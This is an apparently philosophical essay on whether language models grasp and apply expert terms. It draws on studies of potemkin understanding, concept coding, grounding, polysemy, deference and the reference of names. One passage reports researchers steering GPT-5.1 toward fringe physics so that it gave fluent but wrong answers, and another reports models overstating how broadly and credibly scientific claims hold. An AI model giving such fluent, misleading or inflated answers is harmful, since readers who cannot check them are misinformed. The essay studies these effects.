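The study used definitions as keystones. It covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as haiku and slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 per cent of the definitions correct. The models then classified examples as instances of the concept or not, generated new instances under set constraints, and edited examples to make them instances or non-instances.

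The *potemkin rate* is the share of these answers that are wrong, counting only concepts that the model has defined correctly:

$$r=c\cdot\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all answers}}$$

For classification, $c=2$, because guessing would get half the answers right, and doubling the share of wrong answers makes a rate of 1 equivalent to guessing. For the other tasks, $c=1$. Suppose a model defines "haiku" correctly and then misclassifies 3 poems out of 10. Its rate for classification is 2 × 3/10 = 0.6. If it also gets 3 edits out of 10 wrong, its rate for editing is 0.3.

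The table removes the doubling and gives the percentage of wrong answers after a correct definition.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

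In one failed item, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but chose words that didn't rhyme when asked to produce text in that scheme. When asked about its answer, it seemed to recognise that the words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

### Do the errors show that a model lacks the concept?

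That claim about humans needs evidence. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study never gave its tasks to people. The post's author doubts that people would get 20 to 30 per cent of the answers wrong, but this is a guess. (The post also understates the error rates for generating and editing, because it halves them even though the researchers had not doubled them.) Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that the tasks are too hard by giving examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. They selected these examples to make the point, so the examples don't show how often people would fail.

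The formal definition also treats people and models differently. The interpretations in $\mathcal{F}_h$ are idealised to leave out slips such as miscounting the syllables in a line. But the researchers infer a model's interpretation from its answers, so every slip counts as a misinterpretation. By that standard, a botanist who once mistakes a hornbeam for a beech would have potemkin understanding of "beech".

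The errors also have different causes in different subjects. Models did worst at classifying psychological biases, getting 31 to 41 per cent of answers wrong. They had to judge whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a particular bias, and the correct answer was the majority vote of three psychologists. Yet Claude made no mistakes when writing examples of the same biases, and GPT-4o got only 18 per cent wrong. A model that can write a clear example of catastrophizing but disagrees with most of the psychologists about a rambling post may just have a different threshold for what counts as catastrophizing.

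In game theory the pattern was reversed. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9 per cent of the examples, but Gemini and Qwen failed at every game they had to construct. Some of these failures may be due to the constraints, which often required particular payoffs or probabilities. One possible constraint required a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice, counting both players' payoffs. No such game exists, because two players who make the same choice in a symmetric game receive the same payoff.

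The 40 per cent figure therefore shows that a correct definition was a poor predictor of whether these models would apply a term correctly, not what share of concepts they lacked. When the researchers added more keystone questions, requiring several correct classifications as well as a correct definition before crediting a model with a concept, the model's later performance was only modestly better.

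The errors are evidence against the models' referential competence, their skill in applying words to the right things, but they don't show that the models' words fail to refer. An answer can be wrong about haiku only if "haiku" in the answer means haiku, just as Burge's patient could be wrong about arthritis only because his belief was about arthritis. Lack of contact with the things the words refer to doesn't explain these errors, because a poem or a table of payoffs can appear in full in the text. Rhymes and syllables are a partial exception, since they depend on how words sound.

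In a second experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each of nine models to write instances and non-instances of each concept, then asked it in a separate query whether each one was an instance. GPT-4o's answers conflicted with its original labels in 32 per cent of cases. The study treats an interpretation as a function $f$ that gives each string only one value, so conflicting answers about the same string can't come from a single mistaken interpretation. This makes it hard to say what any internal state behind the term stands for, even if the word keeps the reference it inherited.

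The researchers also automated the test, using exam questions from many subjects. Each time a model answered one correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but did not accept this answer when grading it. Across the nine models, about 31 per cent of the grades were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on potemkins, since any mismatch reveals an error in either the answer or the grade. It is a lower bound on errors, but some could be slips in reasoning rather than misunderstandings of the concept.

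### Newer models

The models in the study are no longer current, and some of its results already suggested that the gap could shrink. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, contradicted itself in under 2 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, did so in 2 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for the related DeepSeek-V3. But R1 made more editing mistakes than V3, so a model that contradicted itself less often didn't always apply concepts better.

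*CORE* (2025) found the same kind of gap in mathematics. When a model failed an exercise, the researchers asked it to describe the concept involved, such as linear independence, and in most cases its description was correct and complete. Many failures therefore don't come from ignorance of the definition, but we can't infer from this how often a model that knows the definition fails. A model that solved 99 of 100 exercises might also define the concept perfectly after its one mistake.

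In 2026, models often made mistakes even when judging whether a definition was correct. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing important words. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6 per cent of the correct definitions and rejected 63.0 per cent of the false ones. GPT-5.2 with reasoning rejected 96.1 per cent of the false definitions but accepted only 33.2 per cent of the correct ones. Because there were equal numbers of correct and false definitions, the two models were right about 69 and 65 per cent of the time overall, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

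Some of these mistakes don't look like ignorance of the term. Ejaz and colleagues checked a sample of the correct definitions that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and in 62 per cent of them its criticism was accurate but applied too strict a standard. GPT-5.2 also accepted a false definition of "standby redundancy", the use of spare parts that stay off until a primary part fails. The false definition omitted the words about a primary part, but GPT-5.2 explained it as though they were still there, which suggests that it had the right concept and missed the omission.

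*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested application without definitions. Models had to infer a rule from a few examples, often one involving a simple concept such as "above and below", and apply it to ten new cases. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, solved at least one case in 93.21 per cent of the tasks but all ten in only 23.17 per cent. Its average accuracy was between 61 and 66 per cent, depending on the type of concept. If its mistakes were independent, that accuracy would produce ten correct answers in less than 2 per cent of tasks, so it must have applied some rules much more consistently than others. It was still far ahead of the older and slightly larger Qwen3-32B, which scored 10.5 per cent.

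*Agentic Large Language Models* similarly reports that reasoning models do much better than earlier ones on some tasks, but that their accuracy still depends on how probable the text of the right answer is. The gap between defining a term and applying it has probably narrowed most for concepts with a rule that a model can check step by step. But these later studies used tasks different from those of Mancoridis and colleagues, so they don't directly measure how the gap has changed.

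### Models that label texts for social scientists

Many expert terms have no such rule. Social scientists study *constructs*, such as educational ambition or moral concern, which they must infer because they can't observe them directly. To measure a construct in interviews or online comments, they traditionally train people to label the texts, which they call coding. Many researchers now use language models for this, and the models often agree with trained coders as closely as the coders agree with one another. In one study, GPT-4 identified people's political affiliation from their social media messages with 93 per cent accuracy, which was better than experts did.

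Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, argues that agreement with experts' labels makes a model a reliable coder but doesn't show that the model measures the construct. The model may reach those labels by responding to words that usually accompany the construct, without checking anything that the theory behind the construct requires. Probes can also succeed through word associations, but here the shortcut is in the model's own answers.

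The paper presents no new data but draws on several earlier studies. In one, Ashwin and colleagues had four models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using 19 codes from trained sociologists. For ten of the codes, the models' errors varied with who the interviewee was. For the code for low educational ambition, the errors alone could create a difference between refugees and hosts that wasn't in the interviews. A model trained directly on the sociologists' labels had this problem with only one code, so the task wasn't too difficult.

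The interviews show that a model's errors can distort a finding, but not that high agreement can hide the distortion. The best model's average score was only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement, and an ordinary check would have caught that. A study of speed dating fits Pita's argument better, because it shows that a model and people can agree by making the same mistake. ChatGPT and human raters judged from transcripts whether two people were attracted to each other. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human raters' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the couple exchanged contact details. Both took negative wording as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction.

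How a model applies a term also depends on the wording of the instructions. When researchers asked GPT-4 a separate yes-or-no question about each type of moral appeal, it found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had labelled as appeals to authority. In another study, GPT-4 saw all the types at once and chose which applied. There it overused the authority label, and fewer than one in five of those labels were correct. A model's agreement with experts under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence of how it will apply the term under another.

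Pita proposes to split a construct into small questions that a model can answer by quoting the text. For the moral category of *care*, there are three:

- $c_1$: does the text mention suffering or vulnerability?
- $c_2$: is the welfare of a being that can feel at stake?
- $c_3$: does the writer take an evaluative stance towards the suffering?

A clinical report of an injury passes the first question but fails the third, so it shouldn't count as an expression of care. An explicit rule then combines the answers, each scored 1 or 0:

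$$p(\text{care})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1c_1+w_2c_2+w_3c_3)}}$$

The researcher fits the weights to labels from human coders and compares those weights with the theory. If $w_1$ is large and the other two are close to zero, the labels depend almost entirely on talk of suffering, even if they closely match the experts' labels.

This would make a shortcut easier to find but wouldn't rule one out, because the model could also use shortcuts to answer the small questions. Pita leaves a full demonstration to a later paper. A correct label also probably doesn't have to come from reasoning that follows the theory. A forester who can spot elms but not describe them is still applying the concept of an elm. Agreement with expert coders shows that, on texts and instructions like those tested, a model's labels pick out roughly the same cases as the experts' labels. A researcher who wants to use the model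 on a different population has to test it again on that population.

### Terms applied by eye or hand

Experts apply many terms to things other than text. For example, a doctor looks for swelling in an arthritic knee and feels it for warmth. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined how much a model learns about the sensory and motor aspects of a word's meaning in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*.

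Xu and colleagues started from two large collections of ratings in which people had scored words on various scales. Seven scales covered properties such as how pleasant or concrete a thing is, six covered how much people experience it through a particular sense, and five covered actions with a particular part of the body. The researchers put the same questions about 4,442 words to four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. The first replies stated that the models had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

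The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with each other. They made one comparison for each model on each scale, and the table shows in how many they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the senses or movement | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
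| Movement | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

Text conveyed a flower's pleasantness better than its smell, and it conveyed least about what people do with their bodies. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement, or that knowledge of it may depend more on having a body.

Training on images seemed to help. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on scales that people's ratings link to vision, including touch. How closely a scale was tied to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in that improvement, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement on PaLM.

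But training on images wasn't the only difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On taste, which a photograph can't convey directly, GPT-3.5 fell short of human agreement by 2.79 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.05. Gemini, which also trained on images, fell short by 1.79 standard deviations on vision. Xu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3, which trained only on text, did about as well as GPT-4. Training on images was therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for human-like ratings. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's other ratings, which also suggests that part of the gap comes from what models have trained on.

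Newer models rate words more as people do, but they don't always draw on the same information unprompted, which is similar to the gap between defining a term and applying it. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. In earlier experiments, they asked the same models what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into types, such as emotions or word associations, and compared the mix for each word with people's. No model's correlation exceeded 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models weren't reliably better. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned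 feelings less often.

These studies used mostly everyday words and tested what models can say about the senses, which is still a form of inferential competence. A model could correctly rate beeches as something people know mainly by sight and still be unable to pick one out. To apply the term by sight, it needs image input and training that connects images with the word, and many current models have both.

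With images, a model can also apply a term correctly but describe the evidence for it wrongly. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) describes a model that named a flower's species correctly but gave the wrong number of petals for the flower in the picture, so its explanation didn't show how it had recognised the flower.

Images help less with terms that experts apply by touch. A photograph of a swollen finger joint may not show whether the swelling is hard, as is typical of osteoarthritis, or soft, as in rheumatoid arthritis. A doctor can tell by pressing on it. If she writes "soft" in the notes, even a model trained only on text can use the word to distinguish the two diseases, but it relies on her having applied the word correctly.

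## When experts and others use the same word differently, whose usage does the model follow?

Language models train on both statistics papers and news reports, which use the word "significant" differently. In statistics, a difference between two groups is significant if a difference at least that large would rarely occur when there is no real effect, usually less than 5 per cent of the time. Reporters use the word to mean large or important.

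Two invented trials of a blood pressure drug show how much the two senses can differ. In each trial, half the people take the drug, and readings have a standard deviation of 15 points across people.

| | Large trial | Small trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20,000 | 20 |
| Average benefit of the drug | 1 point | 10 points |
| Chance of a difference this large if the drug does nothing | Under 1 in 100,000 | About 15% |
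| Significant to a statistician? | Yes | No |
| Significant to a reporter? | No | Yes |

A statistician could write that the drug in the large trial had a significant effect, and a reporter could write that it didn't, without the two disagreeing. If a model outputs the statistician's sentence, whether that sentence is true depends on whose sense of "significant" the model is using.

### How context selects a reading

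The model usually follows the usage that fits the surrounding words. As with "stress", attention adjusts the vector for "significant" to its context. Words like "sample" and "control group" move the vector toward the statistical sense, and words like "minister" and "job losses" move it toward the everyday one.

In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2026) assumes that models interpret the text they receive and asks what theory of meaning this design amounts to. Before context modifies it, BERT's starting vector for "rock" is close to "stone" and "boulder" but also to "pop" and "punk". BERT treats "book" the same way, although its two senses, a physical object and a text, are closely related. Linguists call unrelated meanings *homonymy* and related ones *polysemy*, and many think the two need different explanations. A transformer handles both by modifying a single starting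 vector.

The expert and everyday senses of "significant" both involve something worth noticing, so the word is polysemous. Grindrod cites a study in which senses that people judged to be closely related were also closer together in BERT. If that holds for "significant", a model could shift between its two senses more easily than between the two senses of "rock", a stone and a style of music.

"Significant" also has more than two senses. One of the hospital records used in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) describes a patient's history as "significant for" lymphoma and high blood pressure. The doctor means that the patient has had these conditions and that they matter for her care, whatever their size or probability.

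### When the context does not say who is speaking

Suppose a user asks whether a new drug works, and a model answers, "Yes, patients showed a significant improvement." Neither the question nor the answer indicates whether a researcher or a reporter would be speaking. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen described a model's predictions as an average over possible writers, and we can apply the same idea to communities:

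$$p(x\mid \text{text})=\sum_{c}p(c\mid\text{text})\;p(x\mid\text{text},c)$$

Here $x$ is the continuation and $c$ is a community that might have written the text so far. Suppose researchers and reporters write the drug sentence equally often. Researchers follow it with a probability in brackets 40 per cent of the time, and reporters never do. A model that predicts well gives such a continuation a probability of 20 per cent. If it then prints one, the rest of the answer will read like a research paper. Suppose instead that it adds a phrase about patients' lives, which researchers write 5 per cent of the time and reporters 15 per cent. The probability that the text comes from a researcher falls from a half to a quarter, and the model still gives weight to both communities as it continues.

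In most chatbots, attention covers only earlier text, so later words can't change the vector for "significant". When the model printed the word, nothing in the context had selected a sense. Mandelkern and Linzen's worry about a model that belongs to many speech communities applies here. If words inherit reference from their history of use, "significant" has inherited it from two histories, and its reference may be indeterminate.

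This indeterminacy is often harmless. One common approach counts a sentence containing an indeterminate word as true if it is true on every candidate reading, and false if it is false on every one. A benefit of 10 points in a trial of 20,000 people would be significant in both senses, so the model's answer would be true. The same answer about either trial in the table would be neither true nor false, and a reader who assumed one sense would be misinformed about half the time.

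### Do experts settle what a word means?

Many philosophers hold that experts determine what a word refers to because everyone else defers to them. Burge's patient seems to defer in this way when he accepts his doctor's correction about arthritis. If the same is true of models, then when experts and others use a word differently, the model's word refers to whatever the experts' word refers to.

This doesn't help with "significant", because a reporter who calls job losses significant isn't deferring to statisticians. Deference can settle the details of a word's meaning only once something has determined that the speaker is using the experts' word, and the open question was whether the model's answer used that word.

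Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, deny that deference plays this role even for "arthritis". They point out that neither Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* nor Burge's 1979 paper mentions it. On their reading, Putnam says that somebody in the community must be able to recognise gold, which doesn't imply that the rest must defer to that person. Burge simply supposes that "arthritis" has a wider meaning in his imagined community. The argument would work just as well with the name of a doorman, which involves no experts.

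Their historical claim is right about those two papers but goes too far as a claim about Burge's views in general. *Ideal DoLLs as Ideology* (Engelhardt, 2019) quotes another essay, in which Burge describes "patterns of deference" that lead back to the most competent speakers.

Whatever Putnam and Burge believed, Cappelen and Deutsch have a good argument that nobody can say who the relevant experts are. A rheumatologist who speaks only Mandarin knows a great deal about arthritis but has no influence over the English word. A linguist may know the word's whole history but nothing about joints. A leading specialist who speaks English as a second language might wrongly think that "arthritis" also covers ailments outside the joints. If we define the experts as the people who know the disease and also use the word correctly, then they can't be what makes a use correct, because the definition already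 relies on correct use.

Cappelen and Deutsch also argue against Kripke's weaker requirement, that a speaker must intend to use a name as the person they learned it from did. Their example is Alfred, an anarchist who defers to nobody. A neighbour tells him that her baby, Alpha, wakes up at night. Alfred resolves not to intend to use the name as she does, and then complains about Alpha's screaming. Cappelen and Deutsch think he is plainly complaining about that baby.

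This is less convincing, because if Alfred would admit his mistake on learning that Alpha was the other twin, he seems to have the intention he disowns. Cappelen and Deutsch reply that Alfred will refuse to do anything that someone proposes as a sign of deference. But if he refused to do all of these things, it would be much less clear that he was still talking about Alpha.

Instead of deference, they appeal to causal connections among speakers, which they don't expect anyone to reduce to exact conditions. Their paper isn't about language models, but it would support Koch's conclusion that a model's words can refer without an intention to conform. It would also make mixed communities a harder problem. A model's "significant" is causally connected to both statisticians and reporters, and without deference it is hard to see why one set of connections would count more than the other.

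### Who receives deference

Engelhardt thinks that deference helps to fix meaning, but rejects the assumption that people defer to those who know most. Botanists count tomatoes as fruits, but in 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that they are vegetables for import taxes, and anyone who refuses to pay the tax on them as vegetables faces legal consequences. The justices had this power because of their office, not their knowledge. Engelhardt argues that their ruling would have fixed the legal term even if they had taken bribes and every legal scholar had found their reasoning unconvincing. In the European Union, the legal term "fruit" also covers carrots.

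Engelhardt argues more broadly that sexist and racist norms permit men to correct women, and white people to correct others, about almost any word, so English speakers generally defer to socially dominant speakers about what words mean. The legal example supports this less well than it may seem, because a court's ruling changes what counts as a fruit for tax purposes. In one of Engelhardt's other examples, a man with no medical training corrects a gynaecologist about an anatomical term. The norm may decide who wins that argument, but the term still refers to the same part of the body.

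In pretraining, a community's influence on a model's usage depends on how much it writes and how much of that writing developers include. In post-training, developers choose the raters and write their instructions. A company can therefore decide whose sense of "fruit" its model adopts by default, much as the court did for importers. It may well choose experts, for instance by hiring doctors to grade medical answers, but the training method doesn't require this.

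### How models read general claims

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared experts, lay people and models on the same sentences. They studied *generics*, which are general statements in the present tense without a word like "some" or "most". One of their examples, "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", leaves open whether statins do this for nearly everyone who takes them or only for some people.

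The researchers took nine conclusions from psychology and nine from biomedicine. They wrote three versions of each, one as a generic, one in the past tense, and one with a hedge such as "might". On five-point scales, participants rated how credible a conclusion was and how widely it applied, from only the people studied to all people. The participants were 192 lay people, none with more than an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with higher degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 through the companies' public websites. The table shows how far each group's ratings of generics differed from those of lay people.

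| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The models read the claims more broadly than lay people did, though Peters and colleagues had predicted that lay people would read them most broadly. The two groups of specialists read them more narrowly than lay people. Experts from other fields gave much the same ratings as lay people, so the specialists' caution seems to come from knowing the field rather than from having a higher degree.

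The models' ratings fell outside the range between the experts' ratings and the lay people's, so a mixture of these two groups' readings can't explain them. The training text may include writers who are more sweeping than either group, such as people who write press releases. Peters and colleagues also suggest that developers may train models to trust scientific sources as a defence against misinformation.

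A higher rating isn't always a mistake. DeepSeek often cited related findings in support of its ratings, and some of the conclusions have strong support elsewhere. The scales also didn't separate how broad a sentence sounds from how broadly the finding holds. Still, a model that rates a claim higher may pass on a stronger version than its authors intended. If that happened with a claim about statins, the word "statins" would still refer to statins, but readers would get the wrong idea of whom the drugs help.

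The models also differed from each other. The researchers asked how to report a treatment that had worked in one study. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52 per cent of its answers and DeepSeek in 4 per cent. Among people who made a choice, 6 per cent preferred that wording, and most wanted "this study suggests". These results may not hold for the newer models OpenAI has released since.

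### Does more expert text help?

If a model's usage depends on who wrote its training text, training it on more text by doctors should bring its use of medical terms closer to theirs. Keng and Sun compared Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, with a version that other developers had trained further on medical material. In one task, the models chose the definition of a term in a hospital note from five options. In the other, they classified whether a term in a note was jargon, meaning a term that a lay person would be unlikely to understand. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

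| Task | General model | Medical model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 76.1 | 74.1 | 20 |
| Spotting jargon | 58.8 | 53.1 | 50 |

The gap in definitions is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap in spotting jargon is not. Of the 368 terms that only the medical model got wrong, 367 were ordinary words that it had labelled as jargon, such as "tablet". Of the 197 terms that only the general model got wrong, 196 were jargon that it had labelled as ordinary words. Everyday words with a clinical sense, such as "tears" for ruptures in a muscle, are easy to miss in this way.

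The medical training seems to have led the model to treat its input as the words of a different kind of writer, without teaching it more about what those words mean. Keng and Sun found that largely the same parts of both models contributed most to the answers, but the medical model gave more weight to some parts that favoured the answer "jargon". When they adjusted the weights, the medical model's score for spotting jargon rose from 53.1 to 56.1 per cent.

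This evidence comes from one pair of models, both tiny by current standards, and the result may be due to how the developers trained the medical version rather than to the medical text itself. Keng and Sun tried to train a better-controlled version but couldn't get one that was good enough to use. Spotting jargon also requires judging what lay people know, which is a separate skill from using a term as doctors do. Still, the results show that a developer can't assume extra expert text will improve a model's grasp of expert terms.

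### Talking like an expert

Following the experts is harder if a model has to infer from text who they are. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes two relevant kinds of expertise. People with *contributory* expertise can do the work of a field, such as building a detector. People with *interactional* expertise can't do the work, but they have talked with those who can for so long that they understand it and make sound practical judgements about it. The manager of a large physics project needs interactional expertise, and so do its specialists, since none of them can do everyone else's job.

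Collins himself is an example. He has spent 45 years among physicists who study gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space-time. He has twice passed a version of the Turing test in which he posed as one of them.

Interactional expertise is command of a field's language without experience of its practice. Language models may lack it, because on Collins's account people acquire it by taking part in a group's conversations, and models learn mostly from what people write down. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne 2026) illustrates the difference with an early type of laser. Scientists who worked from circuit diagrams put a heavy capacitor on the bench, with a long lead up to the electrode, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, which kept the lead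 short. The written explanation, in terms of electrical inductance, came only later. A model trained on the early diagrams would have had the words and symbols for every part but not the arrangement that made the laser work.

### A paper that physicists ignored

Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. It was well written and looked professional, but the physicists decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the author had achieved little in the field. The paper and the journal cited the same small circle of people, and the argument resembled other papers by opponents of relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements by talking to one another, and that models have no access to those conversations.

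Collins and Thorne didn't show the paper to any model, so their argument rests on how models learn rather than on a test of what they can do. Some of the physicists' reasons for their verdict also concern things that appear in text, such as who cites whom. Collins and Thorne allow that a model might reach the same verdict from written sources, but they object that relying on such statistics would exclude every radical idea at the start. The physicists took a similar risk, and one of them acknowledged that they might be missing an unknown Einstein.

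Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked GPT-5.1 11 basic questions about gravitational waves and about the fine-structure constant, a number that measures the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists marked each answer out of ten. The standard version followed mainstream physics and scored between 6 and 10. Versions the researchers had deliberately steered towards fringe physics scored between 0 and 2 but wrote just as fluently, and the authors who weren't physicists say they couldn't have noticed the difference without help. The researchers call this kind of steering "malignment". The physicists who marked the answers had also set the questions, but biased marking is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

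Collins and colleagues think the standard language model follows the mainstream because most physics on the internet is mainstream. If so, the model would do worse in a field where fringe authors write more than experts.

The steering changed the model's statements about gravitational waves, but probably not what the term referred to. One steered version described them as oscillations of the gravitational field or the quantum vacuum. Like a false sentence about electrons, this description is mistaken only if the term keeps the reference it inherited. A model can therefore inherit a term's reference from experts and still take its beliefs from their opponents.

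In a less formal trial, the same team asked a set of models to write up an imaginary discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the write-ups mentioned this. None mentioned that LIGO couldn't detect such a heavy system. The researchers don't name the models, and a request to write up a finding may discourage objections to it. Even so, a physicist would probably object to calling an object of ten solar masses a neutron star.

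### Questions nobody has answered before

Collins and Thorne also make the much broader claim that models seem to get cleverer only because people keep writing down more answers, and that models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question. To test this, they gave 20 models a new version of the Monty Hall problem in April 2025. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes holding a car and two goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, and switching to the last box doubles the chance of winning the car. In the new version, the contestants are survivors of an apocalypse. Every model advised switching, while all ten people who gave usable answers considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

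This striking contrast is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The puzzle doesn't specify which prize the contestant wants, so the models' advice wasn't wrong. The researchers had also explained the standard solution to the human participants beforehand, which may have led them to look for a twist.

Mathematical results from 2026 count heavily against the claim, because no one had written down the answers for a model to learn. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) described an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely an efficient algorithm can approximate the best solution to many problems.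 OpenAI released the proof with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Collins and Thorne accept that computers can contribute to what they call *hypernormal* science, where researchers agree so much on methods that progress consists of solving predefined puzzles and needs no creativity. They might put mathematics in this category, but Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. By Collins's distinction, a system that produces such a proof is doing the work of a contributory expert.

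These proofs are also good evidence that models can follow expert usage. The Unique Games Conjecture is about graphs in the mathematician's sense, networks of points and lines, and a proof that confused them with the charts of data that most people call graphs would fail. But mathematicians write their definitions down, and software can check a proof against them, so nobody has to decide whom to trust. A physicist reading an unfamiliar paper has no such software, so Collins and Thorne may still be right that models can't judge which papers to ignore.

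## What happens when expert usage changes, is disputed or refers to nothing?

Software can check a proof about graphs because mathematicians agree on what a graph is. Experts in other fields sometimes change what a word applies to, or define it differently from one paper to the next. For much of the eighteenth century, chemists shared the term "phlogiston" for a substance that doesn't exist. In cases like these, a language model may have no settled reference to inherit.

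### How a name can change its reference

In Gareth Evans's example, the reference of "Madagascar" shifted from the African mainland to the island, even though Marco Polo meant to follow earlier usage. On Kripke's account, the name should still refer to the mainland, because the chain of usage should lead back there.

Evans thought that Kripke had put the causal link in the wrong place. The University of Washington's *Evans*, a set of lecture notes on his 1973 paper, explains that he thought the link runs from a thing to the information people associate with its name. The name refers to the *dominant source* of that information, whether or not the information is true. "Madagascar" refers to the island because most of what people now believe about Madagascar comes from the island. If Schmidt had proved Gödel's theorem and Gödel had taken the credit, "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel and not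 to Schmidt, because the false story would have come from Gödel.

Evans also imagined a boy nicknamed Turnip who leaves his town. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, the older residents mistake him for the boy, and younger ones pick up the name from them. After the older residents die, "Turnip" may still refer to the boy if the younger residents heard many stories about him, but it becomes the hermit's name if they heard none.

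In *The Vagaries of Reference*, Michaelson (2022) defends the causal theory by arguing that people can name a thing without meaning to. On his view, later events settle whether a use of a name was a mistake or the start of a new practice, just as later jazz made one of Louis Armstrong's improvisations the first scat singing. In his simplified history of the name "Madagascar", maps based on Polo's book showed a large island with that name, and around 1500 the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias came upon an island he took to be the one on the maps. Michaelson thinks the present use probably began with Dias, because Dias had seen the island himself. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) also places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century.

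### "Planet" before and after 2006

Astronomers changed the definition of "planet" deliberately, whereas the reference of "Madagascar" shifted without anyone intending it. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet in the solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. The word had already changed once, when astronomers accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun.

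| | Ptolemy's astronomy | 1930 to 2006 | Since 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | Planet | Not a planet | Not a planet |
| Earth | Not a planet | Planet | Planet |
| Pluto | Unknown | Planet | Not a planet |

The dominant-source account doesn't explain the change in 2006, since the vote changed the definition of "planet" but astronomers' information still came from the same bodies the day after. It is more natural to say that "Pluto is a planet" was true in 2005 and false in 2007 than to say that Pluto had never been a planet and astronomers had finally noticed. An earlier draft of the definition at the same meeting would have kept Pluto and added three more bodies, and no observation ruled that draft out.

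A current model trains on text from before and after the 2006 vote that reclassified Pluto, and on later text that describes the change. When a passage is dated, the model can follow the usage of the time. Suppose 30 per cent of the undated sentences beginning "The number of planets in the solar system is" come from before the vote. A model that predicts well then gives "nine" a probability of 0.3 and "eight" a probability of 0.7. These probabilities mix two usages of "planet", but each answer the model prints follows only one of them. Post-training usually makes the current usage the default, because raters mark "nine" as wrong.

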